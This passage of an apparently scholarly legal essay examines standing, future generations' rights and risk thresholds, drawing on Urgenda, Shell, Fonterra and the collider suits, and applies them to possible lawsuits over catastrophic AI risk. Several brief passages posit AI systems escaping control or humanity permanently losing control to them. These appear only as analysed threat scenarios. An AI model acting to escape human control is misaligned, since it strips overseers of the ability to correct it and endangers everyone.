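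The next applicants may have better evidence. Müllner, an Austrian, has a form of multiple sclerosis that worsens in the heat. Another applicant has already lost his home in Britain to coastal erosion. Both cases were pending in February 2026.

Associations have had mixed results. In *Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway* (October 2025), the Court confirmed that they could sue but ruled for Norway. The case concerned ten oil exploration and production licences in the Barents Sea. The Court held that a state must assess the effects in good faith before it authorises any potentially dangerous activity that could harm people's Article 8 rights. For an oil project, the assessment must include emissions from burning the oil, even abroad. Norway had not yet authorised production, so it could still assess these effects in time.

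The Court stated this duty in general terms, so it is more useful outside climate law than the carbon budget is. But the duty applies when a state authorises something, and governments do not generally license the training of AI models.

In December 2025 the Court denied standing to Global 2000, an Austrian association that had joined three individuals in asking for a ban on the sale of fossil fuels. The association said it represented the general public. According to ECHR Blog (2025), the judges found it unclear whether the association was dedicated to defending human rights, and associations must supply information about themselves and the people they represent. Associations might solve part of this problem by drafting their statutes better. The Court also rejected the individuals' claim for a ban, because the Convention gives nobody a right to a climate measure of their choice.

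It is also unclear how much membership matters, a question that Verfassungsblog (2026) discusses. People not yet born cannot join an association, so a rule requiring members would exclude any group set up solely to represent them.

### The Dutch collective action and Urgenda

Dutch law allowed such suits long before the Swiss case. Since 1994, Article 3:305a of the Civil Code has let a foundation or association sue to protect other people's similar interests, provided its statutes cover those interests. The organisation does not need members or an injury of its own. The interests must be similar enough for a court to consider them together without examining each person's circumstances. Stricter requirements on governance, funding and representativeness took effect on 1 January 2020, but judges may apply some of them more leniently to groups that pursue an ideal and do not seek damages.

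The Urgenda Foundation used this rule to sue the Dutch state over its climate policy. The government had aimed to cut emissions by 30% from 1990 levels by 2020, but in 2011 it replaced that goal with an expected cut of about 20%. Urgenda relied on a 2007 IPCC report indicating that developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25–40% by 2020. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered a cut of at least 25%, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019.

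The first court relied on the unwritten duty of care in Dutch tort law, the law of compensation and injunctions for wrongful harm. The higher courts relied instead on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention. The state objected that Urgenda was not a victim under the Convention, but the Supreme Court replied that this test determines who can bring a case to the European Court of Human Rights and does not stop Dutch law from letting others sue in Dutch courts.

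The first court also let Urgenda sue on behalf of future generations. On appeal, the judges said they did not need to decide this, because people already alive would suffer from climate change. The Supreme Court likewise based standing on the shared interests of people living in the Netherlands, so the result, as in the Philippines, did not depend on the claims of future generations.

The Netherlands narrowly met the target, helped a great deal by a mild winter and the pandemic, although the government had also adopted measures to comply. Even so, *Urgenda* went further than any other case considered so far, because a court set a national target and ordered the state to meet it.

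### Milieudefensie v. Shell

Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, then tried the same approach against a company. With six other organisations and more than 17,000 individuals, it sued Shell in 2019, when the oil company still had its headquarters in The Hague. On 26 May 2021 the district court ordered Shell to cut the whole group's carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. This included emissions from customers burning its petrol, gas and other products, which make up by far the largest part.

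The district court first had to decide whose interests the organisations could represent. It did not let them act for present and future generations of the whole world, because global warming will affect people in different places at such different times and in such different ways that the judges did not consider their interests similar enough. The organisations could represent present and future generations of Dutch residents, and of people in the Wadden Sea region on the northern coast. The court therefore excluded ActionAid, which works mainly for people in poorer countries. It also dismissed the individuals' claims, because the collective claim already served their interests.

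This is one of the clearest acceptances of future people in a suit against a company, but the living and the unborn again had the same interests, so the court did not have to consider a case in which only the unborn were at risk. The geographical limit also fits poorly with a claim about human extinction. One could argue that extinction, unlike most dangers, would affect everyone in the same way, which would remove the objection about differences, but a cautious lawyer would still claim only for Dutch residents.

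Shell appealed, and on 12 November 2024 the appeal court in The Hague set the order aside. The judges agreed that protection from dangerous climate change is a human right and that Shell has a duty of care to limit its emissions, even where no statute requires this. But they refused to set a percentage by which Shell must cut them. Shell's own target for emissions from its operations and the energy it buys already went further than the order, and the court saw no sign that the company would miss it.

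The judges found no scientific agreement on how much a company like Shell must cut its customers' emissions. The 45% figure came from estimates for the whole world. If a company sells gas to a factory that used to burn coal, its own recorded emissions rise while the world's fall, so the global average can't simply be applied to each seller. The court also doubted that an order would reduce emissions, because other companies could take over Shell's sales.

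Shell (2026) calls this ruling a complete dismissal of Milieudefensie's claims, while Milieudefensie (2026) stresses that the company now has a duty to reduce its emissions. Both descriptions are accurate, but a duty helps a claimant much less when a judge won't order the company to fulfil it.

Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard it on 22 May 2026 and had not ruled by early summer. The association still wants the 45% target. Shell said that such a target would be ineffective and counter-productive (AFP, *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court*, 2026) and that lawmakers should set limits on companies (Insurance Journal, *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions*, 2026). The Supreme Court examines only whether the appeal court applied the law correctly and gave adequate reasons, so it will probably not reopen the scientific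 evidence. It could still find that the appeal court demanded too much certainty from that evidence.

Milieudefensie has started a second case, over new oil and gas fields. It says Shell has an interest in 700 fields where extraction has not begun (Drimble, *Milieudefensie komt met dagvaarding in tweede zaak tegen Shell*). The law firm Loyens & Loeff sees the case as part of a trend in which claimants ask for specific preventive conduct instead of an overall result. A court that forbids a new field does not have to calculate Shell's fair share of the world's emissions. The judges in the 2024 ruling remarked that new fields might conflict with Shell's duty of care, which helps the association somewhat.

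### Smith v. Fonterra

In New Zealand the claimant is an individual, Mike Smith, a Māori elder and climate campaigner with customary interests in coastal land in Northland. In 2019 he sued seven companies, including the dairy company Fonterra and energy, steel and coal businesses. He says the seven account for about a third of the country's emissions. He wants the court to declare that they are acting unlawfully and order them to reduce their emissions to net zero.

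Smith relies on the common law, the rules that judges have developed case by case. He alleges negligence and public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public. He also asks the courts to recognise a new wrong, which he calls damage to the climate system. An appeal court struck out the whole case in 2021. It thought tort law, which usually deals with one person harming another, was unsuited to a problem that almost everyone causes and suffers.

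In February 2024 the Supreme Court of New Zealand unanimously restored all three claims. It pointed to nineteenth-century river cases, in which judges had held individual polluters responsible even though the damage came from their combined waste. A private person suing in public nuisance has traditionally had to show damage different from everyone else's. The court thought Smith might meet this requirement because of his land and customary interests, and it left open whether to keep the requirement. It also rejected the companies' argument that the country's climate legislation had displaced the common law.

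The Supreme Court decided only that the claims were arguable enough to go to trial, much as the Philippine court did in 1993. As of 2025, the High Court had scheduled the trial for 2027. Smith still has to prove a breach of duty, causation and a workable remedy, and parliament could end the case earlier by passing a law that excludes such claims.

A German appeal court accepted part of the same idea in the RWE case. According to *De doorwerking van internationaal recht in klimaatzaken tegen bedrijven*, a Dutch article on climate suits against companies, the judges fully accepted that a company can be liable in proportion to its contribution to climate damage. The claimant, a Peruvian farmer, lost because the court put the risk of a flood reaching his house at only about 1%.

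### From a state's duty to a company's

The European Convention binds states, so nobody can sue Shell in the European Court of Human Rights. A claimant against a company has to find the duty in national law, usually in tort. The Dutch judges used human rights and United Nations guidance on business to interpret the unwritten duty of care, whereas Smith relies mainly on older cases about shared pollution. One advantage of suing companies is that judges are more used to ordering a company to stop something dangerous than to telling a government to rewrite its energy policy. Shell's argument that lawmakers, not courts, should set limits on companies is weaker where lawmakers have never addressed the danger.

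The standard of care is harder to define for a company than for a state. States have promised in treaties to limit warming, and judges can hold them to those promises and divide the remaining emissions among them by population or capacity. There is no comparable method for dividing emissions among companies. The appeal court in the Shell case therefore accepted that the company had a duty to limit its emissions but found no percentage to enforce. Claimants who ask for a particular precaution avoid some of this difficulty, but they must show why a careful company would take it.

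The objection that competitors will fill the gap also differs from Switzerland's argument about its small share. Cutting Swiss emissions slightly lowers the world's total, whereas cutting a company's sales may not lower it at all if a competitor takes them over. Suppose an oil company sells 100 barrels, 30 that it produced and 70 that it bought from others. It could meet a 45% reduction target by reselling 45 fewer of the barrels it buys. The producers would sell those barrels through another trader, and motorists would burn the same amount of fuel.

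The district court had answered in 2021 that competitors also have a duty of care, and that it remained to be seen whether they would replace Shell's sales. The first point is sound in principle, since a company should not escape a duty because others might breach theirs. But an injunction has to be effective, and a Dutch order against Shell does not bind other companies, such as a trader in Singapore.

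How far competitors can fill the gap depends on what the court forbids. Another trader can take over reselling oil within days, but a new oil field takes years to develop, and few companies can do it. AI developers can similarly argue that a rival will build whatever they do not. Only a few companies can build the most advanced systems, so stopping one might delay the danger, but the delay could be short if its rivals are only months behind.

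## Whether people who may never exist can hold rights

No successful claim described so far has depended on whether future generations hold rights, because living people also had a stake in each case. Human extinction makes that question harder to avoid, because most of the people it would affect, if it affects them at all, would never be born.

DeGrazia (2012), in *Just(ice) in Time for Future Generations*, asks whether we can have obligations to persons who "will, or may, exist in the future". Climate lawyers can usually assume that later people will exist, and argue about the condition of the world those people will inherit. Someone who sues to prevent extinction cannot assume this, because her complaint is that there may be no later people.

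The basic objection to rights for the unborn is that a right has to belong to someone. On this view, a woman born in 2100 may one day have a right to clean water, but she has no rights in 2026, so a court in 2026 cannot find that anyone has violated her rights. Germany's Constitutional Court accepts this view, while Colombia's Supreme Court has said that fundamental rights already protect the unborn.

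### Rights on condition of being born

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg answered the objection in a 1974 essay, *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*. He thought a being can have rights only if it can have interests, because otherwise nobody can do anything for its sake. A redwood tree therefore has no rights. An unborn child has no interests yet either, but the law already protects the interests it will have. It can hold a right to property before birth, which lapses if the child is never born. If someone carelessly injures it in the womb, it can sue after birth.

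Feinberg extended this reasoning to people who will live centuries from now. We do not know who they will be, but we know that they will need living space, fertile soil and fresh air. He compared them to shadowy figures in the distance. We have a duty not to throw bombs at them, even if we cannot tell who they are or how many there are. He concluded that future generations have rights contingent on their coming into being, and that these rights protect their later interests against damage done today.

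Feinberg then imagined a case in which no future people come to exist, because everyone alive converts to an ascetic religion and agrees never to have children again. The species would die out within decades. He thought this would be a "deeply moving tragedy" but would violate nobody's rights. Nobody could complain on behalf of future people, because there would be no such people to wrong.

His argument has six steps:

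1. Only a being that can have interests can have rights.
2. People not yet born have no interests now, but will have them if they are born.
3. The law can protect those later interests today, on condition that the people are born.
4. Nobody has an interest in being born, so nobody has a right to it.
5. After extinction nobody else is born, so the condition fails.
6. Extinction therefore violates no right of anyone who would have been born later.

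Lawyers can answer the claim that rights require interests by pointing out that the law gives rights to companies and, in Colombia, to the Amazon. A legislature could likewise create a legal person called "future generations" and appoint a guardian to sue on its behalf. This legal person would exist today, so its rights would not depend on anyone's birth. But Feinberg was asking what it makes sense to say about the unborn themselves. Judges who apply an ordinary right to life are also unlikely to create a new legal person to hold it.

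The idea of protecting future interests in advance works well for forests or the climate, but the comparison with unborn children has limits. A child injured in the womb sues after birth, whereas a suit to prevent harm to future generations has to come before they exist. Property is a closer parallel, because someone may have to hold it for the child until birth. But the law limits how long people can keep property from the living for the sake of people not yet born. Feinberg quotes a jurisprudence textbook, according to which nobody could now order their fortune to accumulate for a hundred years before going to their descendants. A judge could have similar doubts about restricting an industry today to benefit people in 2200.

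Extinction raises a bigger problem. Feinberg assumed that our descendants are as certain to be born, in the normal course of events, as a child already in the womb. A claimant who fears extinction disputes this. Suppose she proves a 10% chance that an AI system will kill everyone next year. None of the people who would be born later could both hold the right and suffer the extinction. If the system does kill everyone, they never exist and never hold any rights, and if it doesn't, they are born and have not suffered this harm.

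One could try to avoid this problem by giving people a right to come into existence. Feinberg could not think of a good reason for such a right, though he allowed that there might be one. Oddly, a couple who decided against having a child might violate it. Even strong supporters of future people's rights do not go this far. The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which a group of experts adopted in February 2023, state that they do not oblige anyone to give birth. According to *Children and Future Generations Rights before the Courts* (Nolan, 2024), they define future generations as those that "do not yet exist but will exist". This definition includes Feinberg's condition.

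Feinberg's conclusion is also limited, because in his example everyone agrees to the extinction and nobody is killed. An AI catastrophe would kill billions of people who had not agreed to it and who have a right to life. His argument also leaves contingent rights to people who are born later and then die in the catastrophe. If it happened in 200 years, everyone alive then would have met the condition of being born.

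The argument therefore excludes only the people who would have been born after the extinction. Some people who worry about extinction think these future people are most of what is at stake, since humanity might otherwise last for a very long time. Their exclusion would matter less to a court, because the deaths of everyone alive would by themselves make the harm serious.

### People who owe their existence to the harm

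Another difficulty, the non-identity problem, concerns people who are born after a harmful decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains that what people do now affects who will exist later. Suppose that two workers meet while building the dangerous dam, and 80 years later their granddaughter loses her home when it fails. She sues the company, which replies that without the dam she would never have been born, so the dam has not made her worse off. In court, this would be an argument about damages, which normally aim to put a claimant in the position she would have been in without the wrong. The court could answer that the company broke a safety rule meant to protect whoever lives below the dam. The problem matters less in a suit brought before the dam fails, because a judge can order the company to strengthen the concrete without knowing who will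 be born. It does not arise for a claimant who was already alive when the company made its decision.

### What a lawyer can use instead

Edith Brown Weiss, whose work inspired the *Oposa* suit, proposed that generations hold rights as groups. In her 1989 book *In Fairness to Future Generations*, she argued that each generation holds the planet in trust and must pass it on in comparable condition, with a comparable range of resources and with fair access to it. The next generation has a right to this whoever its members turn out to be. This deals with the non-identity problem, because the generation alive in 2100 can complain about a ruined planet even if different policies would have produced different individuals.

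Giving rights to future generations as groups does not solve the problem of extinction, because neither a generation with no members nor a person who is never born can hold a right. A lawyer could instead argue that the right belongs to humanity as a whole, which exists today and which extinction would destroy. It would help this argument that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has described humanity as a "moral and legal community that endures over time" (para. 311, quoted in Lawrence (2026), *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Future Generations*). Judge Staton similarly relied on the survival of the nation in her *Juliana* dissent. But only living people can speak for humanity in court, and they disagree about which risks humanity should take.

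Relying on the ordinary rights of children now alive is simpler, and Nolan explains that children also have practical advantages as claimants. A child makes an otherwise abstract group concrete for judges and attracts media coverage. Suing for children also avoids giving the unborn a separate legal status that opponents of abortion might exploit.

Nolan, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, warns against treating children and future generations as the same group. Lawyers often equate the two deliberately. In a South Korean climate case, they argued that the children bringing it were the "future generation" mentioned in the constitution's preamble. Colombia's Supreme Court called the young claimants in a case before it future generations without explaining why, although their complaint had argued the point at length. Nolan's main concern is that courts that merge the two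 groups may overlook conflicts between them.

AI could create a conflict between the interests of children alive today and those of people born later. A child with an incurable disease might benefit from rapid AI research that found a treatment within ten years, even if the same research increased the risk of a catastrophe in 2150. Her lawyer could not fairly claim to represent the people alive in 2150 too. A court that treated her as part of a future generation might never consider who else should be heard.

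In *Mathur v. Ontario*, a climate case brought by young people, an Ontario court distinguished the claimants' own generation from future generations. In 2020 it allowed the claimants to represent both, and it understood future generations as people "who do not yet exist". It applied Canada's test for public interest suits, under which a court considers whether the issue is serious and fit for a court, whether the claimant has a genuine interest in it and whether the suit is a reasonable way to bring it to court. In 2023 the court ruled that unequal treatment of future generations was based on "generational cohort", not age. Canada's constitution expressly prohibits age discrimination but does not mention generational cohort, so future generations did not have the same equality argument as the young claimants.

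John Knox, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and the environment, suggests defining a future generation as everyone who will be alive in a particular year, such as 2100. That group would include people not yet born, along with many who are already alive and have rights now. This definition would help a lawyer whose client fears serious harm in 2100, but if humanity went extinct before then, the group would have no members.

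A lawyer can also rely on a duty that the state owes to nobody in particular, such as Germany's duty to protect the natural conditions of life. A state can breach such a duty while people are still alive, so the breach does not depend on anyone being born later. A state cannot satisfy a duty to preserve something "for future generations" by making sure that there are none, so a defendant would have a poor argument if it objected that the duty then has no purpose. The lawyer would still have to find someone entitled to sue.

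### Extinction, survivors and loss of control

How well each approach works depends on the outcome a claimant fears. One possibility is extinction. Another is an engineered pandemic that kills half the population and leaves the survivors' descendants with a much poorer and more dangerous world. A third is that people permanently lose control of AI systems but go on having children. Those children might be healthy and well fed, but AI systems would make the important decisions.

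| Legal basis | Extinction | Catastrophe with survivors | Permanent loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent rights of the unborn | Covers people born before it, not those who are never born | Covers people born afterwards | Covers people born afterwards, if the law protects their interest in governing themselves |
| Rights of generations as groups | Works only if humanity as a whole holds the right | Covers each later generation | Covers each later generation, which would have fewer choices |
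| Rights of children now alive | Covers them if it happens in their lifetimes | Covers them if it happens in their lifetimes | Covers them if it happens in their lifetimes |
| Duties owed to nobody in particular | Applies if the duty is broad enough | Applies if the duty is broad enough | Applies if the duty extends beyond the environment |

A catastrophe with survivors raises the fewest difficulties. People born afterwards would have the same basic needs as people today, and a court can recognise illness or hunger as harm. The defendant could raise the non-identity problem, because a disaster on this scale would change which people were born, but that objection would not defeat a claim by someone already alive.

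Permanent loss of control is harder to describe as a violation of rights. Feinberg's examples of future interests were physical, such as soil and fresh air, and people born under AI control might have enough of both. A defendant could add that they had never known anything else and seemed content. Brown Weiss's approach has an advantage here because it compares the choices open to different generations, so a court would not have to decide whether the later one was unhappy. The German idea of intertemporal freedom is also relevant, but it protects only people who are alive when the state acts.

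In a case about extinction within the next few decades, living people are by far the best claimants, because they can base their claims on the threat to their own lives. A court could treat the absence of later generations as a wrong in itself only if it recognised either a general duty or a right held by humanity as a whole.

### The two advisory opinions of 2025

Two international courts discussed future generations in 2025, in advisory opinions on climate change. In an advisory opinion, a court interprets the law at the request of states or international bodies but does not decide a dispute. The UN General Assembly had asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) what states must do to protect the climate for "present and future generations". Lalonde (2026), in *Implications of the ICJ's Advisory Opinion on State Obligations around Climate Change*, credits youth groups, including Pacific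 Island Students Fighting Climate Change, with making the rights of future generations a key question before the Court.

In its opinion of 23 July 2025, the ICJ called present generations "trustees of humanity" who must pass on dignified living conditions (para. 156). This is close to Brown Weiss's idea, but the Court gave it much less legal force. It said that intergenerational equity, the principle that each generation should leave the next a fair share, guides judges in interpreting existing rules "without displacing or exceeding the limits of the applicable law" (para. 157). The principle is not a separate obligation under the climate treaties (para. 178).

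States must still have due regard for the interests of future generations when they carry out their existing obligations. This could influence how a court interprets a treaty or a rule of customary law (law that arises from the general practice of states), but it would not create new duties for states.

The ICJ said that whether individuals can bring claims against states depends on the particular treaty (para. 111). The question put to the Court mentioned individuals of both present and future generations, but the Court did not give a separate answer for future generations.

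Opinio Juris' *Not Only Humans, Not Only the Present* (2025) treats the passage about trustees as explicit recognition of intergenerational equity. That is fair, but the Court can recognise the principle without recognising a right. Only the Court's vice-president, Julia Sebutinde, said in a separate opinion that states owe their climate obligations to future generations too. According to a commentary published by the University of Auckland, the Court's opinion leaves room for it to say so later. Lawrence is more critical, fearing that a government could satisfy the due-regard requirement by saying it had considered future people and then do nothing for them.

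The Inter-American Court of Human Rights (2025) was bolder in an advisory opinion requested by Chile and Colombia. The official summary, *Advisory Opinion AO-32/25* (2025), describes a collective side of the right to a healthy environment that is "owed to both present and future generations". According to Lawrence, the full opinion also identifies an emerging trend towards recognising future generations as holders of rights (para. 307) and cites the Maastricht Principles. The opinion leaves unclear whether anyone could bring a case to the Court on their behalf.

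The Maastricht Principles are contested as evidence of existing law. The *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that human rights law has never been limited to present generations. But a UN special rapporteur on climate change wrote in 2023 that the Principles might be "more prescriptive than clarificatory", meaning that they may set out what the law should be more than what it is.

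A different part of the Inter-American opinion is more useful for claims about extinction. The court held that international law bans causing massive and irreversible damage to the environment, and that this ban is peremptory, meaning that states cannot set it aside by agreement, just as they cannot set aside the ban on slavery. The court reasoned that human rights depend on a habitable planet, so a legal system that allowed people to make the planet uninhabitable would undermine the rights it already guarantees.

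This ban forbids the conduct itself, so it does not require an unborn person to hold a right. The reasoning also seems to extend beyond the environment. Human rights depend on there being humans to hold them, so a lawyer could argue that conduct likely to cause extinction would undermine those rights even more completely than damage to the climate. But the court limited its conclusion to environmental damage, and showing that a rule is necessary does not prove that states have accepted it. The ICJ's list of the most directly relevant law, issued less than two months later, includes no such ban.

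The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights is preparing a third opinion. In September 2026, Lawrence expected it to appear within months. The request for the opinion names future generations as a vulnerable group, so the judges could say whether those generations hold rights.

### Humphreys and his critics

Some scholars think lawyers should stop appealing to future generations altogether. In *Against future generations*, the legal scholar Stephen Humphreys argues that the phrase obscures more than it explains in climate debates. He examines its associations with sacrifice and legacy, and the practice of giving future costs and benefits less weight than present ones. He also objects that it is unclear where the present ends and the future begins, since our living children are not future people and future people are constantly being born.

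According to Nolan, Lawrence has replied that the membership of the legal category "children" also changes constantly, and courts manage to apply it. This seems a sufficient answer about boundaries. Wewerinke-Singh, Garg and Agarwalla reply more broadly in *In Defence of Future Generations* (2023), drawing on indigenous law and environmental cases to argue that ideas about obligations between generations are more varied than Humphreys suggests. Humphreys answered his critics in *Taking future generations seriously* (2023).

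The dispute is also about whose interests come first. Lawrence suggests that the ICJ may have said little about future generations because emphasising them could appear to favour richer countries over poorer ones. A farmer whose crops are failing now may reasonably object to being told that the main victims have not been born. Jones (2025) similarly argues in *No Future for Future Generations* that international environmental law's idea of future generations includes only some people.

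Humphreys's point about boundaries matters little for extinction, which would leave no future generations to distinguish from the present one. The concern about whose interests come first is more relevant, because humanity could last so long that the number of possible future people would outweigh almost any burden on people alive today, if a court were willing to count them. A judge who hears only that trillions of lives are at stake cannot tell whether this justifies delaying an AI system by six months or banning it permanently.

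## How likely and how personal a catastrophe must be

Living people can sue over a threat to their own lives without arguing that future generations have rights, but they still have to persuade a judge that the threat is real. Courts faced this question when people in several countries, starting in 2008, sought to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator under the French-Swiss border, because they feared it would destroy the Earth.

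### The collider suits

The collider belongs to CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva that 20 European states ran in 2008. In March of that year, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued CERN and several American agencies in a federal court in Hawaii. They said the collisions might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the planet, or start one of two runaway reactions that would end all human life.

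The plaintiffs relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of any "major Federal action" before taking it. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case because American involvement in the Large Hadron Collider was too small to count as a major federal action. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than 10% of the construction cost, and was only a non-voting observer on CERN's council. She did not decide whether the plaintiffs had standing. She accepted that the scientific debate concerned more than physicists, but said that Congress had not passed the Act to let that debate take place in federal court.

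Wagner appealed. In *Luis Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason, which was that he lacked standing:

- On injury, he needed a "credible threat of harm". He had alleged at most that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences", which the judges treated as speculative fear.
- On causation, CERN had designed and built the collider and controlled it. The destruction of the Earth would not be the result of a missing American environmental study.
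- On redress, nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so it was not a party. An order against the American agencies would not stop the collider.

The ruling is short and, like the later one in *Lighthiser*, not binding. For someone who sued an American AI developer directly, its reasoning on injury would be an obstacle, but its reasoning on causation and redress would not, since a court could order the company itself to stop.

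European claimants were also unsuccessful. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, reports that a Swiss lawsuit failed because a treaty gives CERN immunity, and that the European Court of Human Rights refused an urgent request in a brief email without giving reasons.

Germany's Constitutional Court, the BVerfG (2010), gave much fuller reasons. A German woman living in Zürich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, wanted her government to use its CERN membership to limit the collider's energy to levels that older machines had already reached. She said that in the worst case the planet had less than five years left.

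The judges' principles look very favourable to someone in her position. The greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. Current science must "practically exclude" an apocalyptic outcome of a research project (para. 12). If scientists are discussing a comprehensible way such harm could happen, or experts cannot fully rule it out, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state is itself helping to create the risk, it must stop (para. 13).

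The woman still lost. According to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), a news report, the judges found her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about". They said isolated warnings were not enough (para. 15), and that a claimant must show a plausible connection between the experiment and the feared disaster, however large the disaster (para. 26). Otherwise people could block any research project by inventing a disaster it might cause. The few scientists who thought the danger possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, while most of their colleagues thought the models had been refuted (para. 21).

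A claimant in Germany therefore has to substantiate the danger before she can argue that its size justifies accepting a lower probability. The BVerfG contrasted the collider with nuclear power, where everyone agreed that lethal radioactivity existed and argued only about how well engineers could contain it. AI seems to fall between the two. Many specialists take the danger seriously, but there is no general agreement that it exists, as there was with radioactivity. A claimant might manage to substantiate the danger, which the Zürich woman failed to do, but the judges left the weighing of scientific disputes to the government. A court would ask whether ministers had considered the relevant research, and would probably not replace their conclusion with its own.

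### A tiny chance of losing everything

No judge decided whether the collider was safe. Johnson, a law professor at the University of North Dakota, tried to work out how one could. He began with the usual way of deciding whether a precaution is worth taking, which comes from the American judge Learned Hand. A careful person takes a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L:

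B < P × L

If the loss of everyone on Earth is infinite, the formula stops working. Even a one-in-a-trillion probability makes the expected loss infinite, so no benefit could justify running the collider, while a probability of exactly zero makes the expected loss zero and lets it run. Two physicists who defended the collider had written that it posed "no risk of any significance whatsoever". That phrase could fairly mean either probability, so the outcome would depend on which one the judge chose.

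Putting a finite price on humanity helps less than one might expect. Richard Posner, another American judge, did this for an earlier accelerator on Long Island and concluded that it might not be worth running. Johnson repeated the calculation with different guesses that he thought were equally reasonable.

| | Posner | Johnson |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the research over ten years | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion |
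| Cost of building and running the machine | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Chance of extinction over ten years | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Loss from extinction | $500 trillion | $180 trillion |
| Expected loss | $0.5 billion | $0.18 billion |
| Net benefit | –$0.1 billion | $1.1 billion |

The $180 trillion seems to leave out Posner's doubling to allow for future lives. With the doubling, the loss would be about $350 trillion and the net benefit about $0.95 billion, so the machine would still look like a good investment.

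The calculation is less sensitive to its assumptions when the probability is higher. Economists often value a life at around $5 million, based on the extra pay people demand for dangerous work. At that value, a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of $400 trillion, more than three times the world's annual economic output. No plausible change to the value of a life would make that loss small. But a judge would have to accept the 1% estimate and then ask how much a court order would reduce the risk. If stopping one company lowered the risk from 1% to 0.99% because its rivals carried on, the order would be worth $4 trillion on these figures, but nobody can measure that difference in risk.

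### When the experts are on trial

A judge who cannot check the physics would normally turn to expert witnesses. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a federal judge first screens their evidence, asking among other things whether a theory is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it and whether it is generally accepted in its field. In the collider case, the decisive test was the experiment that the claimants wanted to prevent. General acceptance was little help either, because the scientists whose opinion the judge would need also wanted to run the collider. Johnson wrote that the possible witnesses all had something to fear, either losing their livelihoods or losing their lives.

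He suggested that judges instead examine how far to trust the people who say something is safe. He listed four things to look for: scientific theory too new to rely on, mistakes in the particular calculations, groupthink and similar failings, and self-interest. Courts have long dealt with this kind of evidence. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* blamed NASA's organisational culture as much as the foam that struck the shuttle.

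CERN's arguments that its collider would not create a dangerous black hole changed several times. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that the new collider might, if space has extra dimensions. The next argument was that any such black hole would evaporate at once, but a respected theorist questioned this in 2004, and CERN eventually stopped relying on it. Johnson thought that so many changes should make a judge cautious, but he took no position on whether a court should stop the collider.

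This approach applies fairly well to AI companies. If a case reached the stage at which each side must hand over its documents, the claimant could find out whether a company's safety staff had objected to a release, or whether managers had shortened a test to meet a deadline. Such evidence would show that the company's reassurances deserve less trust, but not how likely a disaster is, because the danger also depends on what the company is building.

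The physicists also had an argument that did not require anyone to trust them. For billions of years, cosmic rays have struck the Earth's atmosphere and produced collisions like the collider's without doing any damage. Developers of advanced AI have no comparable safety record to cite, and claimants have no earlier AI catastrophe to cite either.

A judge persuaded that a danger was real could act on quite a small probability. In *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.* (1946), a railway wanted to stop a mine in Kentucky from removing the pillars of coal that held up a mountainside above its track. The trial judge refused, partly because a landslide would kill people only if a train was passing at the time. The appeal court reversed his decision, saying that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

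Johnson considered this reasoning highly applicable to the collider. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the trial judge in that case had found that the ground would possibly, and even probably, slip, and everyone understood how a landslide could kill passengers. The law on preliminary injunctions (orders that apply until the trial) has also become stricter. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about naval sonar and whales, the Supreme Court held that anyone who wants such an order must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. A claimant who puts the risk at 1% would have great difficulty meeting that standard.

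### The two federal tests for future harm

A claimant in an American federal court must first show that a future injury is close and probable enough to give her standing. The leading case is *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad, because they thought officials would probably pick up their calls and emails with clients and sources.

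The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the claimants lacked standing, because a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and theirs was speculative. Officials would have to target the claimants' contacts and use this particular law to do it, a special court would have to approve, and the interception would have to succeed and include the claimants' own messages. Some claimants had spent money on flying abroad to talk in person, but the Court said that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a hypothetical harm.

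In a footnote to the same judgment, the Court acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm as enough. A year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, it presented the two phrases as alternatives, so a claimant needs to satisfy only one. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), it added that a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk of future harm can support a request for an injunction, but a claim for damages generally needs more. The Court has never said what percentage counts as substantial.

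A claim about AI also depends on a chain of events. A company would have to build a system powerful enough to be dangerous, the system would have to escape control or fall into the wrong hands, the safeguards would have to fail, and any attempt to stop it would have to come too late. If each of these four steps had a 50% chance, given the steps before it, the overall risk would be about 6%. At 30% each, it would be a little under 1%. Most people would be alarmed by either figure if it were their own risk of death, but a judge who follows *Clapper* may reject the claim because the chain has so many links, without weighing the overall risk. A federal court has already applied *Clapper* to a suit against an AI developer, in *Hunt v. OpenAI*.

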